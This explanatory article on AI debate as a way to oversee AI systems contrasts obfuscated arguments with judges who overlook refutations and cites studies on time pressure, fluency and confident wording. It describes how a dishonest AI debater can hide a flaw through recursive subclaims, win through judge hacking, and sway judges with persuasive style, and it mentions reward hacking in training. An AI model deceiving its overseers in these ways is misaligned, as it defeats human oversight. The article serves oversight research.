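# Obfuscated arguments or inattentive judges: what the evidence from AI debate shows

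## AI debate and two reasons a wrong argument can win

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, who decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, which relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where the claim fails, the side with the wrong answer can win. The judge may overlook a flaw that the opponent has pointed out, or the opponent may be sure that there is a flaw but unable to find it. Both cases appear in a table of results as a judge accepting a wrong answer, but their remedies have little in common.

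### Why supervisors may be unable to check an answer

Developers commonly use human feedback to shape how language models behave. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this method relies on people's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable.

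People often cannot check an AI system's work themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need so long to verify one contract that even a single rating would be too expensive. Judges may also be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run, an example mentioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a research project in social science. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one, and the finished paper might show no trace of this.

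AI agents can already produce more text than people can read. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) reports that METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence and was still unsure whether the AI was telling them the truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training can make human review harder still, because optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

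Researchers call the problem of rewarding the right behaviour under these conditions scalable oversight. Debate is one of several proposals for solving it.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements until they reach a limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater has a motive to expose the other's errors. Debaters can choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. However, experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer to see whether honesty wins.

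Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, instead of listing every consideration about the two places. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

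This matters most when the whole argument is far too large to read. Suppose, to adapt another of their examples, that Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion. The judge cannot count them, so the rules require Alice to split her total into one count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits it the same way, and so on. After 40 halvings the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check Alice's additions along the way and test whether that number is prime. Breaking a claim into supporting subclaims like this produces an argument tree, and a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly is a leaf. With q subclaims at each of d steps, the tree has q^d leaves, and one debate visits only one of them.

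A judge H who can carry out only quick checks can, alone, settle questions that have a quick solution. With one adviser, H can settle questions whose answer has a quickly checkable proof. When an opponent joins in, Alice can win on a question q if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is some statement x she can make such that H sides with her whatever reply y Bob gives. Further rounds add more quantifiers. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

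They offered this as an analogy, not a forecast, and it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. That is a strong assumption in the prime-counting game, because Bob has to know which half is wrong at every halving.

### Training and one-off use

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AI systems, rather than just a way to reach a verdict on one question. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards over many debates, so the debaters gradually learn to argue in whatever way wins. After training, the system can answer a user's question without a debate.

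Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in this way on mathematics problems. In each one-sided debate, the model played both a proposer, which offered a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes went to the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

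In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debate to inform individual judgments, not to train a model. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two copies of an AI model, and asked them to choose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

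A judge's mistake costs more in training. In one-off use it produces one wrong verdict. In training it is also a reward, and a debater that has stumbled on a trick that works will use it more often. The standard of success is correspondingly broad. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium of the game, a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, leads the answering system to be right on almost all questions. (Some researchers also use the word debate for a round of discussion among models that ends in a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, keep this apart from debate before a judge, which is the only kind at issue here.)

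### How researchers measure a debate

A judge's score after a debate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, right or wrong, and no opponent replies. Carro and colleagues found that consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which was 51.25% before and 48.75% after.

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge reaches the right verdict. For a safety method, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct, is more informative. A judge who sees 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and accepts them all has an accuracy of 80% but a false positive rate of 100%.

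Judge hacking means winning through a judge's systematic errors rather than the argument's merits. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to please the judge, with no critic involved. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

Debate is meant for systems that surpass their supervisors, so experimenters also have to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. Many do this by showing the debaters a source, such as a story, that the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their own experiment, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels that the debaters picked. One debater argued for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the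 time. In debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies to score a win. Shah and colleagues point out a limitation of this approach, which is that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas future systems may surpass their judges in reasoning and persuasiveness too.

### One wrong count, two ways to win

Suppose Alice's count of prime numbers is one too high because somewhere she counted a number that is not prime.

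In one version of the story, Bob knows where the error is. He steers the debate through the 40 halvings to the number 91, which Alice has counted as prime, and points out that 91 is 7 times 13. The judge could confirm this with a quick calculation. But 91 looks prime, the session has been long, and Alice writes confidently about her method, so the judge gives her the win even though Bob has done everything an honest debater can do.

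In the other version, both debaters know that Alice's total is wrong because they remember the correct one from a table. The table has no entries for smaller ranges. Alice's own counts come from a program that made one error, she does not know where, and neither debater has enough computing time to recount. Each time the range is halved, Bob can only guess which half contains the error. His chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Even if he could recount the last million numbers himself, his chance would be only about one in a million. The debate therefore almost always ends at a number that Alice has classified correctly. The judge checks that number carefully, finds that she is right, and gives her the win without having made a mistake about anything that came up.

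The judge can't simply believe Bob when he says the total is wrong, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a correct total.

Alice's argument in the second version is an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has a false conclusion, and both sides know it contains a flaw, but an equally able opponent cannot find the flaw with comparable effort. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that people could construct such arguments in real debates about physics. The table is artificial. In more realistic cases, a debater knows from experience or trained intuition that a conclusion is wrong. That judgment may be sound even if the debater cannot turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

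To refute an argument, a debater must find the flaw, explain it in terms the judge can check, and get the judge to accept the explanation. Bob failed to convince the judge in one story and failed to find the flaw in the other. Both failures have the same effect on judge accuracy and the false positive rate, because each adds one accepted wrong answer.

### Different remedies

If judges overlook flaws that opponents have shown them, it makes sense to try to improve their judgment. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes among several judges, more weight for people who judge well, better instructions and practice. They added that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence. More time might have helped the judge who mistook 91 for a prime. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rewriting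 one side's arguments in a manipulative style shifted people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. They mention checklists and explicit criteria among the remedies that other researchers have proposed for biased judgment. The rules of debate can also compensate for some of the judges' errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a verifier that consults people often enough to overcome random noise in their answers, and that should also withstand some systematic error.

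Even a perfect judge would not have helped Bob when he had to guess. Solving this problem requires a protocol, a set of rules for the debate, under which Alice cannot benefit from a flaw that nobody can find. Li and colleagues propose one that lets Bob object to the structure of Alice's argument. Suppose that a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she cites at random, he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding one that does not support the claim. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this sensitive to error.

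By that standard Alice's exact prime count would lose, since one misclassified number makes it false. So would an honest, correct count presented in the same way. There are about 41 billion primes below 2^40, and she could still defend the looser claim that there are at least 30 billion. If that were false, more than a quarter of the numbers on her list would not be prime, and Bob would soon find one by picking at random. An argument that still holds despite small errors is called stable, and the remedy limits debate to conclusions that have stable arguments.

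Barnes and Christiano reached a similar limit. They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of that kind. Better rules may not overcome this limit. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box, which means asking people questions without knowing how they reach their answers.

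## What makes an argument obfuscated

In the second prime-counting debate, Bob lost because neither he nor Alice could say where her error was. Not every argument with an elusive flaw is obfuscated, however. Barnes and Christiano set out five conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. Only a few steps are flawed, though they are enough to make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so large that someone searching it without a clue will probably miss them.
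4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are.
5. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, should have come to light.

The last condition concerns the honest debater's own argument. Even if that argument is correct, a dishonest debater can object that an argument so long must contain a flaw somewhere. The judge could dismiss this objection if it were clear that an able opponent would have found any such flaw by now. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why the honest debater may be unable to show this. The claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only through intuition built on long experience, which the judge cannot check.

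If neither Alice nor Bob had known the correct total, Alice's wrong count would have been a shared mistake rather than an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano want a method that extracts whatever a model knows, and no set of rules can extract knowledge that neither debater has. They are also concerned with harm from misaligned systems rather than incompetent ones.

Bob could find a flaw in Alice's argument by picking steps at random if it had many flaws, or by reading all of it if it were short. Debate is hardly necessary for a short argument anyway, since both debaters could write out their full reasoning and a model trained to imitate a human checker could review it.

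If Bob knew where the flaw was, he could lead the judge to it. If only Alice knows, his task is harder, but the rules of the debate can help him use her knowledge. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, so that Bob would at least notice a deliberate lie. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination, in which Bob questions a saved copy of Alice from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answers to that dispute. Neither method helps if Alice does not know where the flaw is.

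If honest debaters could show that any flaw in their arguments would be easy to find, the judge could accept only arguments for which this had been shown. Obfuscated arguments would then lose, however well hidden their flaws were.

Later definitions leave this condition out. Shah and colleagues describe a claim broken into subclaims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which one, and the opponent can do no better than guess. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one whose flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters to find, which allows a dishonest debater to force a draw. These broader definitions cover some arguments that a judge could learn to recognise.

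The definitions do not cover arguments that are merely slow to refute. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that take so long to rebut that a dishonest debater can stall until the judge "runs out of patience". The honest debater knows what is wrong with the argument but lacks the time to explain it.

### One false leaf among many

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can hide a falsehood. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F, which both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. The second claim means "if A, then F", and is false only if A is true and F is false. Together the two claims imply F, which is false, so one of them must be false too, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

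Alice now has to support both claims. For A, she picks another even-chance statement, B, and argues that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. For A ⇒ F, she picks C and argues in the same way. This gives four leaves, exactly one of which is false:

| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
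| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

In the first row, A is true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. Since C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is also false. The other three leaves are true. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one in four, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

The second split has an odd form because it keeps Alice from adding unnecessary errors. If she had supported A with the simpler claims B and B ⇒ A, B might have been false even though A was true. With the form she uses, a true claim has only true subclaims and a false claim has exactly one false subclaim, so there will still be only one false leaf however many times she repeats the split.

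After ten levels of splitting there are 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who checks fifty of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 973 leaves. Finding a flaw would be much easier if there were more of them. With twenty false leaves, fifty random checks would find at least one about 63% of the time (1 − (1 − 20/1,024)^50 ≈ 0.63).

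A cleverer search would not help much, because the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box applies here too. If an argument needs all of its 1,024 independent leaves to be true, the bound implies that a checker needs at least 922 checks to be right 95% of the time about both sound and unsound arguments, even with an honest debater's help. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that spot checks can be enough if the result is stable. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks stable, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

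The argument in the logic example is no longer obfuscated if a debater can tell whether A, B, C and the rest are true. At depth ten there are 1,023 such statements, but Bob needs to evaluate only ten. He starts with A. If it is true, the error is under A ⇒ F and he evaluates C next. If it is false, the error is under A and he evaluates B. He repeats this until he reaches the false leaf. Imperfect knowledge also helps. If he is right about each statement 90% of the time, and his mistakes are independent, he has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of reaching the false leaf at the first attempt, compared with 0.1% if he guesses. If he is right only 60% of the time, his chance is 0.6%.

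This is a weakness of the example, because the leaves are no simpler than the claims they support. To decide whether B ⇒ A is true, the judge would normally need to know something about A and B, and if the judge can find that out, Bob probably can too. A more convincing example would have intermediate claims that are hard to check, supported by leaves that are each easy to check.

### The factors of RSA-2048

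Prime factors provide such an example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that a number of this size is not prime without revealing its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find those factors on an ordinary computer.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says a primality test showed the number is composite, and offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that each claim seems about equally likely to be wrong.

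The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contained a factor could factor the number in about a thousand halvings. As the debate continues, the ranges shrink until only one candidate is in dispute. The judge can check by division whether it is a factor, and it almost certainly won't be. But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two steps must be wrong but it is impossible to say which.

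Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look too different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof about the primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The judge could then treat the lack of a known mistake as evidence that the proof has none, but could conclude very little from the lack of a known factor. Judges could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. Barnes said much the same to Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview, adding that the proof would not be very long. The example therefore counts as obfuscated under the shorter definitions but fails the fifth of the original conditions.

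Other cases are less obvious. Barnes and Christiano mention wrong proofs that people believed for years. They also give a recipe for hiding flaws in ordinary-language arguments, which they used in their physics debates. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed, and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues for the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

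### How hard is too hard

With unlimited computing power, Bob could find any flaw. He could divide RSA-2048 by every candidate factor, or check all 1,024 leaves of the logic example. Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends on how much the debaters can compute. The logic example is obfuscated for a debater who can make only fifty checks, but not for one who can make two thousand.

The gap in effort between the debaters also matters. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flawed subclaim may take far more computation than creating the subclaims. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater only has to split a range of numbers into pieces, while the honest debater has to factor RSA-2048.

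Complexity theorists have studied problems like this independently of debate. In *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017) discuss search problems, such as factoring, in which a solution always exists and is easy to check but may be hard to find. They define a class of these problems based on finding an error in a formal proof that has a compact description. If a proof in a sound system reaches a false conclusion, it must contain an error, but knowing this doesn't show where the error is. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) considers bogus proofs in resolution, a simple logical system, and shows that finding the invalid step is at least as hard as any problem in the class PLS. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PLS problems.

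In other cases a little more effort is enough. A participant in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, calls these weak obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice has to find the best of many options. She presents the best one she has found in an hour, knowing she would probably find a better one if she kept looking. Bob may be unable to beat her answer in an hour but able to in two. Researchers could detect this by giving one debater more resources and seeing whether the verdict changes. Factoring is different because there are few useful intermediate steps between having nothing and having a factor, so a moderate amount of extra work may achieve nothing.

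### What debaters with limited computing power can support

The PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend it to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Some newer work makes the same assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little a judge needs to read, but its debaters are "all-powerful provers".

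Barnes and Christiano did not expect real AI systems to have such power, but they had hoped that a model might learn compact representations of problems whose solutions would be exponentially long in terms that people understand. The debaters would then need to explain only the parts in dispute. They later came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, can support only conclusions in MA.

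MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is very powerful, writes down one proof of manageable length. Arthur, who has limited time, checks the proof and may use random choices. MA does not allow a long exchange in which Merlin guides Arthur through an enormous argument without ever writing it down. Complexity theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested having both debaters write out their arguments in full, in terms the judge understands, and letting each quote from the other's text, so that the honest debater could always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement to quote. According to the reply under the post, this would work and may be close to how debate would run in practice. But it is possible only if the arguments are short enough to write out, and the original aim was to deal with arguments too long for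 that.

Debate can still save the judge a lot of time. In the basic protocol that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, one AI writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there are a million steps, the judge checks one, but the debaters have to produce and examine them all. Breaking the problem into ever smaller subproblems was meant to spare the debaters this work. According to the paper, if neither debater knows which subproblem's answer is wrong, the opponent has to check every step after all.

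Barnes and Christiano think this limit matters in practice. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer, but they are much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson can verify at every step. Experts keep their reasoning short by using specialised concepts that a layperson lacks. A model that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position. Human-readable arguments might then be so unlike its own way of thinking that it could not find an error in them, or it might find errors but have no way to convince the judge that they are errors.

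### Why a correct argument can look the same

The judge can't reject every argument that is too long for anyone to check fully, because some of those arguments are correct. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks fifty steps at random and finds no errors. That would always happen if the argument were sound, but it would also happen 95% of the time if one step were false. The judge's confidence that the argument is sound should therefore rise only from 50% to 51%. If the judge had instead been choosing between no false steps and twenty, the same result would have raised that confidence to 73%.

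A correct argument is fragile if a single error would invalidate it. Even its honest defender may find it hard to express much confidence in it. If someone is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 steps, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 36% sure that all the steps are true.

Barnes described a fragile argument of this kind to Filan. A model might trust a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But the debaters are unlikely to remember how the rule performed on particular examples. The figures might be right, and neither side could find the error if they were wrong.

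Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument differs from the reasoning that would have led a debater to believe the conclusion. This is often true of honest arguments because honest debaters have to replace their intuitions and shortcuts with steps that a judge can follow. The second is that the argument is long and depends on many steps being correct.

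Another reader of their post suggested debating whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that an odd choice of method in mechanics might look "a bit fishy", but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

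The judge still needs a rule for arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. Accepting them rewards obfuscation, but rejecting them lets a dishonest debater defeat a correct but fragile argument by insisting that it must contain a flaw. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem either, because debate would be unusable if it kept ending in draws, as Barnes told Filan. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, like that of Li and colleagues, rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

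It is less clear how often obfuscated arguments would arise. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (January 2021), Rohin Shah agreed that the problem seemed challenging but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a dishonest debater has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult in many other subjects, and people may be able to tell that it is. Barnes was pessimistic in the interview with Filan, but said the team had not established its claim firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it.

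## How judges are fooled when the flaw can be found

A wrong argument can win even when it isn't obfuscated, because the honest debater must not only find the flaw but also explain it, and the judge must accept the explanation. To find the flaw, the debater must identify a particular statement as wrong, not just know that there is an error somewhere. To explain it, the debater must give the judge something to check with the knowledge and tools the judge has. To show that 91 is not prime, for example, the debater could say "91 is 7 times 13", but "trust me" would give the judge nothing to check. To accept the explanation, the judge must give it due weight in the verdict. An obfuscated argument keeps the debater from finding the flaw, whereas an inattentive judge fails to accept the explanation even after the debater has found the flaw and explained it.

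The chance of a successful refutation is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. Suppose honest debaters find half of the flaws and explain 90% of those, and judges accept 90% of the explanations. The debaters then refute 40.5% of wrong arguments (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). They would refute the same share if they found 90% of the flaws and explained 90% of those, but judges accepted only half of the explanations. Judges who accepted every good explanation would raise the share to 81% in the second case, but only to 45% in the first, because debaters would still miss half of the flaws.

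Psychologists have studied several conditions under which people accept false or empty statements they might otherwise have rejected. In most of these experiments, participants have to notice the flaw themselves, whereas in a debate the opposing debater can point it out to the judge. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about when judges accept flawed arguments.

### Time limits

Many psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive answers from the slower reasoning that can correct them, and a hurried judge may never get to the slower reasoning. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with political headlines from social media. Each participant judged 16 headlines, half of them false. About 600 people answered first within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, then again with no time limit and nothing to memorise. About 400 others answered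 just once, with no time limit.

When people reconsidered, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Bago and colleagues found that extra time helped equally whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics. This counts against the argument, made by some psychologists, that people use deliberation to defend what they already believe.

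In a preliminary experiment with politically neutral headlines, people who first answered in a hurry and then reconsidered were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who answered only once, with no time limit. Similarly, a judge who forms an opinion during Alice's opening statement may not give it up completely when Bob replies.

Since the hurried participants also had dots to remember, the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, left out the memory task. They had 760 people judge 32 headlines and gave half of the participants a limit of six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. The difference is small, but the limit was only slightly shorter than the median answer time of 6.9 seconds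 in a pilot study without one. Accuracy fell for both true and false headlines, so the hurried participants were worse at telling them apart but not more gullible overall. A debate judge with the same problem would miss good refutations and also fall for bad ones.

Limiting reading time can cause errors even when people have unlimited time to think about their answer. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent headlines to the smartphones of 110 people three times a day for two weeks. Some were real, and others contained falsehoods that an AI model had inserted. When participants had only seven seconds to read, they rated the false headlines 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Their ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. A judge who skims a long transcript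 and then ponders the verdict is in a similar position.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats whether judges should always take longer as an open question, because slower judges produce fewer verdicts to train on. According to the agenda, an ideal judge would decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly. It also mentions that people find it hard to keep paying attention when nearly everything they check is fine, a problem that more time would not solve.

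### Fluent and confident wording

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement processing fluency. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes the most common explanation for why fluency affects belief, which is that people learn from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. Ease is a reasonable cue up to a point. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one. But a claim can also feel easy because the print is clear or because the reader has seen it before, and people are more sensitive to the feeling than to its source.

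*Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed statements on a white background, some in black and others in yellow. Participants judged the yellow statements true at about chance level and the black ones true more often, whether or not they were true.

Repetition has a similar effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. Earlier work had found the effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate or knew the relevant facts. However, repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. Ye and colleagues suggest having people assess a statement when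 they first see it, so that later repetition influences them less. A debate judge could do this by noting whether each claim seems true when it is first made.

Most of these experiments use statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, so participants have little except fluency to judge by. A judge who has just read that 91 is 7 times 13 has better evidence, so fluency may matter less. It could still matter if the judge doesn't check the multiplication, or if the refutation is much harder to read than the claim it refutes.

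Readers of AI-generated explanations also respond to length and confident wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In a further experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths and with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

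Readers were better at judging the answers when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This remedy requires control over the wording, because a dishonest debater who is free to choose its own words will sound certain.

UK AISI points out that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly by tone, confidence and crispness. These features are informative only if speakers who are right show them more often than speakers who are wrong. If training rewards debaters for winning, both sides have a reason to adopt whatever tone persuades the judge, and the judge can no longer learn much from it.

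### Missing expertise

A judge who reads slowly and ignores tone may still not know enough to notice a flaw. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. For each participant, Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract. The sentence, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, gave an equation as part of a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols might stand for.

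On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more on average than the one without it. The difference depended on their field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

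Only the last two groups and the overall average showed a statistically significant effect. Experience reading research did not help. People who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between the groups but did not test this, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

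Irrelevant neuroscience can impress people in much the same way. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2008 study, this time with 430 people whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. One item was about how people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one just restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the tendency to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

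The brain scans raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But expertise did not make people significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Experts were less impressed by irrelevant science, but some still gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing. The effect also varies with the material. When Väth and colleagues gave a single item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over the years, the neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2.

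A debate judge compares two sides instead of rating one text. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, had 255 people compare good and bad explanations. Participants usually picked the good one, but *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports an exception when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. Seeing both sides therefore helped, but not when only the wrong side had impressive material.

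None of these participants had an opposing debater to help them. A critic could expose the equation in the abstract without using any mathematics, by pointing out that the symbols are never defined. Many people who could not have spotted the problem themselves could follow that point. In a debate, noticing flaws is the debater's job. The experiments show that laypeople often fail to do this, but not how well they follow a refutation.

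### When someone points out the flaw

Studies of mock juries come closer to a debate, because a lawyer can expose the weaknesses of an expert's evidence in cross-examination. Jurors need this help because, according to *The Message or the Messenger*, both they and professional judges struggle to tell sound science from science with flawed methods.

*Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment in which cross-examination that highlighted the flaws in a low-quality study made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly by making their discussion more productive. Some earlier experiments had found a similar benefit. Others had found none, possibly because their participants did not deliberate as a group. If so, a judge who reads a debate alone may gain less from a good rebuttal than several judges who discuss it.

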